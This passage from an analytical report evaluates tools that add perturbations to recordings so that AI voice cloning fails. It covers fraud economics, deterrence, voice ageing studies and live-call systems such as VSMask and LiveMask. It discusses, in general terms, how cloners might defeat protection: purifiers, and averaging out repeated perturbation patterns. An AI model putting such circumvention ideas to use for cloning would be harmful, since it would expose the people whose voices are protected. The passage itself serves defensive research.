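Purification may also leave the clone less convincing. If attempts with purified clones succeeded only 70% as often, the return would be $3.50 minus 10 cents, or $3.40. The fraudster also has to pay for other things, such as finding phone numbers and making calls. The table shows what remains:

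| Other costs per attempt | Profit, unprotected target | Profit, protected target |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | $1.40 |
| $4 | $1 | −$0.60 |

In the first case, both kinds of target are profitable, but a fraudster with limited time would choose the unprotected one. In the second, the protected target is no longer worth attacking. Nearly all of the difference comes from the lower success rate rather than the 10 cents of computing. A protection that permanently makes clones a bit worse could therefore deter a fraudster more than one that takes longer to remove.

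In both cases, the fraudster can still target somebody else. The protected person benefits, but the number of frauds may not change.

If fraudsters move on from protected targets, fraud falls overall only when unprotected targets become scarce. A fraudster who picks people at random and skips anyone protected must check an average of 1/(1 − a) people to find one unprotected target, where a is the protected share. That average is 1.01 when 1% of people are protected, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Zhao's prediction of fewer scams therefore requires either widespread protection or cloners who give up instead of moving on.

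DeFake proposes that social media and streaming companies apply the protection, since they are better placed to do so than individual users. A platform could protect every upload by default, along with the old recordings it still hosts. It could also replace the protected versions as methods improve, which would help against cloners who have not yet saved a copy. But if one tool protected millions of voices, a purifier for it would become far more valuable, and the purifier's developers could spread their costs over many more clones.

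Zhao's argument is most convincing for amateurs, for whom the main obstacle is effort. A pupil who wants to clone a teacher's voice with a web app may never have heard of purification, and may well lose interest if the first two attempts sound wrong. But the pupil could get unprotected audio by recording the teacher in class. And if a cloning service adds a cleaning step for bad recordings that also removes perturbations, everyone who uses the service gets purification without any extra effort.

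Someone attacking one chosen person cannot switch to an easier victim, which could make protection more useful, but the attacker often stands to gain more. At the same 1% success rate, a fraud worth $243,000, the amount stolen in the 2019 case, would return $2,430 per attempt on average. That would cover even the search that cost $184 per success in the earlier calculation. Executives who are worth impersonating have also often given talks and interviews. Protection has the best chance against a targeted attack when the victim is a private person with few public recordings and the attacker has little money or skill.

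All of this depends on how cloners respond to obstacles, which defenders of these tools mostly assume. Yu and colleagues test what a hypothetical attacker who gathers public recordings and has moderate computing resources could do. Zhao's prediction is an expert judgement, and the Scientific American article gives no data on how real cloners behave. A cloning service could collect this data by comparing how often customers give up after uploading protected and unprotected clips.

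### Would the threat of consequences deter cloners?

Deterring cloners is different from making cloning harder or more expensive, because deterrence works on cloners who could succeed but decide not to try. To be deterred, they have to know about the protection and expect something bad to happen if they ignore it.

Protection tools are designed to be hard to notice. Yu and colleagues want their perturbations to avoid arousing suspicion, which also means that a cloner gets no warning. Xu scored protected recordings with software that rates noise from 1 to 5 (cleanest). AntiFake's standard run scored 1.9 to 2.5, while Silence-the-Mimic was less noisy, at 3.5 to 3.8. A cloner might hear the noise in an AntiFake recording and blame a bad microphone.

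A speaker could label a recording as protected. Some mass cloners would skip it, but a determined one would learn from the label that the recording needs purifying. A label would also deter some cloners from using an unperturbed recording, at least until they found out how many labels were false.

Nightshade's developers aim more specifically to deter companies from scraping pictures without a license. In Big Brains' *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, a University of Chicago podcast, Zhao says that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". A company that scrapes millions of pictures risks damaging an expensive model if enough of the pictures are poisoned. It can lawfully license pictures instead.

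Neither condition holds for a fraudster who clones a voice. A failed zero-shot clone wastes a few seconds and leaves the model intact, and nobody would license their voice for fraud. A failed fine-tuning run wastes more time, but the cloner can go back to the original model. The argument applies better to companies that collect speech to train commercial models, since they have more to lose and could pay for recordings.

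Laws against circumvention probably add little deterrence. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. But anyone can play a protected recording, so the perturbation does not control access in any obvious way. Copyright also covers the recording, not the voice. Even if a court applied the law to purification, a fraudster already faces punishment for the fraud. The law would be a stronger deterrent to a company that openly sold a purifier.

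Other laws apply whether or not a recording is protected. In a post about the competition, the FTC lists its rules on telemarketing and impersonation among its tools against deceptive cloning, and says that there is "no AI exemption" from existing law. It also warns that companies that release tools open to misuse without guardrails may, in some circumstances, be liable for assisting illegal activity. The agency compares this with its work on robocalls, where it found it more effective to act against companies further up the chain.

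One possible guardrail is a consent check, in which a cloning service could ask the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and compare the voice with the uploaded recording. This would make cloning harder for every recording, including clean ones that are already public. The service can also change the check when cloners find a way around it, which a protector cannot do with a published perturbation. But a cloner who runs an open model, like the 18 that Jin and colleagues tested, does not have to pass any check. Consent checks are therefore most useful against amateurs who depend on hosted services, the same group that perturbations are most likely to discourage.

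### When protection leads people to publish more

Free protection that slightly raises the cloner's costs may still not be worth using. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that tools of this kind can make some people less safe. Someone who would have kept their photos offline may post them because they trust the tool. If it later fails, they are more exposed than they would have been without it.

Whether a voice tool does more harm than good in this respect depends on how many such people there are. Let r₀ be the risk that someone clones a person who publishes unprotected speech, and r₁ the lower risk with protection. Let s be the share of the tool's users who would otherwise have published nothing, and assume that their risk would then have been zero. Without the tool, the average risk is (1 − s)r₀. With it, everyone publishes and the average risk is r₁. The tool therefore increases the average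 risk if

s > 1 − r₁/r₀.

The right-hand side is the proportion by which protection reduces the risk. If protection cuts the risk by 20%, the tool does harm on average once more than 20% of its users publish only because of it. If protection cuts the risk by 90%, that share would have to be more than 90%. The calculation leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as an audience or an income, which may justify a higher risk. It also overstates the harm to people whose voice is already available elsewhere, because they would face some risk even without the tool.

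What developers tell users affects s. The makers of Glaze say they have repeatedly explained its limits on their website and download page, on Twitter and in emails. People had downloaded the tool more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and it is hard to know how many took in the warnings. A headline figure like AntiFake's protection rate of over 95% could easily give a speaker more confidence than the paper's discussion of future techniques supports.

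The break-even share also changes after publication. A tool that cuts the risk by 90% at first might cut it by only 20% once a good purifier is available. If half of its users had published only because of it, the tool would lower the average risk at first and raise it later. Those users could then delete their recordings from the web, but not the copies cloners had already saved.

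## Can it protect audio that matters only for a short time?

Some audio needs protection only briefly. Even if every perturbation eventually fails, one could argue that a failure two years from now does no harm if the recording is only worth misusing this week.

Suppose, for illustration, that protection has a half-life of one year, so half of the perturbations that work today will have failed a year from now. The chance that a given one still works after t years is then 0.5^t, which is about 98.7% after a week, 94% after a month, 25% after two years and 3% after five.

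The formula assumes that a cloner has to wait for a better model, but a cloner may already have a working purifier on the day of publication. If there were a 40% chance of that, the chance that the protection holds for a week would be 0.6 × 0.987, or about 59%, and shortening the deadline could not raise it above 60%. This is a realistic worry, since AudioPure appeared in the same year as AntiFake.

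### The words go stale, but the voice does not

A recording of a sales forecast can still be used to clone the speaker's voice months later, when the forecast is out of date, because the cloning model generates speech with new words. An interview about last year's budget is as good a sample of the speaker's voice as one about this year's.

This matters most for people who publish regularly. Suppose a podcaster has released a protected episode every week for five years, and a cloner has saved them all. The newest episode is very likely still protected, but the oldest has only a 3% chance of being so. The cloner needs only one unprotected episode, so the chance that the podcaster's voice is still safe is at most 3%.

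The reply therefore holds only if nobody keeps the recording, if the misuse must happen by a certain time, or if the voice changes so much that old recordings are no longer useful for cloning it.

Speakers can rarely be sure that nobody is keeping a recording. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), who built *VSMask* to protect live speech, assume that cloners hide in chat groups, join public online meetings and record what they hear. Liu and colleagues add that people who limit what they post online can still be recorded at live-streamed events.

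Protection is more promising when the forger faces a deadline. A fake statement by an election candidate does most of its damage before the vote, so the forger can't wait two years for a better model. But most candidates have given speeches for years, and the forger can use any of them. The deadline therefore mainly helps people who are new to public life, and only against fakes meant to influence the election. After the vote, a fraudster can still clone the candidate's voice from the same recording.

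In a live call, a fraudster may have only minutes to act. A fraudster who wants to phone an executive's assistant while the executive is still in a meeting has to use the voice-cloning tools already available. If the fraudster has no older recording of the executive, a perturbation that defeats those tools is enough.

### How quickly does a voice change?

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voice sample cannot serve as a permanent record of the speaker, because the vocal folds and vocal tract change with age and pronunciation can shift after a move to a new region. If such changes were fast enough, an old recording would become useless to a cloner even after its perturbation had failed.

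Speaker verification researchers measure how fast a person's voice changes by comparing recordings made years apart. They report the equal error rate, which the VoicePrivacy challenges also use and where 50% amounts to guessing.

*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tracked 293 people who posted videos online, some for up to 17 years. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2023) used celebrity recordings from the United States and a collection of Finnish interviews. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) used speeches by 393 members of the Israeli parliament.

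| Speakers | Study | Gap | Error with no gap | Error after the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, online video | Ai and colleagues | 10 years | 2.89% | 3.87% |
| Mandarin, online video | Ai and colleagues | 4 years | 10.52% | 13.72% |
| US celebrities, men | Singh and colleagues | 10 years | 1.60% | 3.49% |
| US celebrities, women | Singh and colleagues | 10 years | 1.59% | 3.89% |
| Hebrew, parliament | Marmor and colleagues | 15 years | 2.15% | 4.58% |

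These changes are small. With an error rate of 3.87%, the software still matches about 96% of genuine pairs recorded ten years apart. A perturbation with a half-life of one year would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting ten years. Some of the increase in error may not be due to ageing, since Marmor and colleagues note that recording conditions in the parliament probably changed too.

Ageing affects some people more than others. In the English data from Ai and colleagues, the error rate over ten years rose from 4.15% to 6.77% for women but only from 3.54% to 4.09% for men. It hardly rose for people over 60. The average similarity between a speaker's old and new recordings took about ten years to fall below 0.5. Wang and colleagues use an encoder of the same design and accept a voice as the same person at a similarity of 0.25, so a recording made ten years earlier would normally pass.

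Much longer gaps do seem to raise the error rate. For the Finnish men, it was 5% with no gap, 19% after 20 years and 52% after 40. For the women, it was 10%, 22% and 41%. But only 13 people in the collection had recordings about 40 years apart, and the language and recording conditions differed from those in the software's training data.

A voice also varies over a few months. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) used recordings of 373 people made over 90 days and counted how many genuine clips fell below a fixed matching threshold. With the better of two encoders, the share rose from 5.2% at the shortest gap to 13.0% at the longest. A bank would wrongly reject more customers at that rate, but the change would hardly hinder a cloner, since 87% of the clips still matched.

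Children's voices change faster. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested recordings of eight children made once a year from first to fourth grade. The baseline system had an error rate of 22.5% within first grade. When it compared first-grade recordings with later ones, the rate was 29.5% after one year, 32.8% after two and 34.7% after three. The paper's best system still had an error rate of 32.6% after three years.

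Children are therefore the best case for temporary protection, though the sample included only eight of them and the software struggled even with recordings from the same year. A clone made from a six-year-old's video will still sound like a six-year-old when the child is ten. The child's parents would probably notice, but a distant relative might not.

All these studies compare real recordings with each other, so they show how long a voice stays recognisable, not how well a clone made from an old clip would work. A future cloning model might also learn to correct for age, since ageing evidently follows some regular pattern. When Marmor and colleagues trained models on pairs of recordings from different years, two of the models could roughly estimate how much time had passed, although their estimates for a 14-year gap were only 8.5 and 10 years.

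### Protecting speech as it is spoken

Most protection tools need a finished recording and take seconds or minutes to process it. In a call, each sound has to leave the speaker's device almost immediately, so live systems do most of their computation beforehand, using a few recordings of the speaker. These systems could protect someone when a fraudster calls to record their voice.

VSMask predicts a perturbation for speech the person has not yet spoken. A neural network takes in 1.25 seconds of sound and computes a perturbation for a 0.4-second stretch that starts 0.4 seconds later. The computation takes about 0.2 seconds, so the perturbation is ready in time and does not delay the call. The network has no earlier audio to use at the start of a call, so VSMask covers the first 1.65 seconds with a fixed perturbation designed to work whatever the person says.

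Wang and colleagues also tested VSMask in a single quiet room. A laptop half a metre from the speaker played the perturbation aloud while a phone a metre away recorded the conversation. When the perturbation reached 50 decibels, against about 75 for the speech, the verifier accepted none of the clones.

LiveMask, the live version of a tool called ClearMask, removes 16 narrow frequency bands from the voice and adds an echo too short for listeners to hear as separate, but adds no noise. The software works out both changes in advance from 150 seconds of a person's speech, then applies them unchanged to everything that person says. *ClearMask* (2025) reports a delay of about 30 milliseconds, the length of the echo.

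Enkidu adds one repeating pattern per speaker. Applying it takes at most 0.4% of the audio's length, or about a quarter of a second for a minute of speech. In its tests, the results depended heavily on the verifier. One verifier rejected at least 89% of the clones from every cloning model, while another never rejected more than 31%. The tests covered only one speaker.

SpeechShield prepares a general perturbation for each speaker, then adjusts it to each new segment of speech in a few steps. Liu and colleagues measure success mainly by how unintelligible the clones are. For a 0.9-second segment, 0.65 seconds of computing gave clones with a word error rate of 75%. Reaching 90% took 1.9 seconds of computing for segments averaging 3.4 seconds. The device has to collect a whole segment before processing it. Even in the faster case, the first sound would therefore reach the listener about 1.5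 seconds late, which is acceptable in a broadcast but awkward in a conversation.

The table gives the main results. Except for SpeechShield, the last column shows the share of clones that verification software rejected.

| System | Added delay | Cloning models tested | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSMask | none, because it predicts ahead | AdaIN-VC, AutoVC, SV2TTS | 100% on the model it was made for, 85–100% on the others |
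| LiveMask | about 30 ms | YourTTS, DiffVC, AGAIN-VC | 99.7–100% |
| LiveMask | about 30 ms | ElevenLabs, Play.ht | 98.8%, 97.4% |
| Enkidu | processing time of up to 0.4% of audio length | six text-to-speech models, none newer than 2022 | 64–76%, averaged over five verifiers |
| SpeechShield | 0.65–1.9 s of computing, plus the segment | five fine-tuned text-to-speech models | word error rate of 75–90% |

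VSMask did worse when other researchers tested it. *ClearMask* reports that VSMask stopped only 66% to 86% of clones from the three open models in LiveMask's row of the table. LiveMask has the best results there, but those open models also date from 2022 or earlier, and a commercial service can change its model at any time.

SpeechShield is weak against zero-shot cloning, which is a particular problem for live use. A cloner who records one call may get only a short clip, which suits zero-shot cloning better than fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues tested SpeechShield against the zero-shot voice-conversion model Seed-VC, the clones kept a speaker similarity of 0.79. Adding a term that pushes the speaker embedding away from the real voice lowered this to 0.19, but they consider this extension outside the scope of their paper.

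Whether a tool works in real time also depends on how much protection the user wants. Pal and colleagues list SafeSpeech among the methods that support real-time use, but Liu and colleagues found that it took 3.4 to 6.3 times as long as the audio itself to meet their strict protection targets. At that rate, it would fall further and further behind a live speaker.

### What speed costs

A live system has little or no time to search for the best perturbation for each clip. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of skipping that search on the model AdaIN-VC. The verifier accepted 8.6% to 12.5% of the clones when they repeated one fixed perturbation throughout the speech. It accepted none when they computed a new perturbation for each clip, but the computation took about 20 times as long as the clip. VSMask's predicted perturbations also reduced acceptance to 0% on this model, so prediction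 can avoid the loss of protection when the protector knows which model the cloner will use.

SpeechShield shows the same trade-off. The clones' word error rate was about 70% with no adjustment to the individual clip and over 90% after a few more steps. LiveMask gave up more sound quality than protection. Its recordings scored 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the changes are imperceptible, compared with 4.26 for those from the slower ClearMask.

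A repeated pattern might also be easier to learn and remove. Wang and colleagues warn that a cloner could capture it during a pause in the speech. In principle, a cloner could also line up many repeats and average them. Because the speech would differ each time, it would tend to cancel out, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√n over n repeats, while the pattern would stay the same size.

None of these studies measured whether this works. *Enkidu* reports that most of the protection survived four simple operations, such as lowering the sampling rate and filtering out noise, but none of the four involves estimating the repeated pattern. *ClearMask* describes a failed attack by a cloner who knows the method and tries to undo the echo. But that test used the slower version, which also changes the texture of the sound in a way that is hard to reverse. LiveMask leaves that step out because that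 step requires the whole recording.

Developers can improve a live system's protection between calls, which they can't do for files that are already online. Liu and colleagues expect new text-to-speech models to weaken existing defences and plan to keep improving SpeechShield, but updates can't protect calls that a cloner has already recorded.
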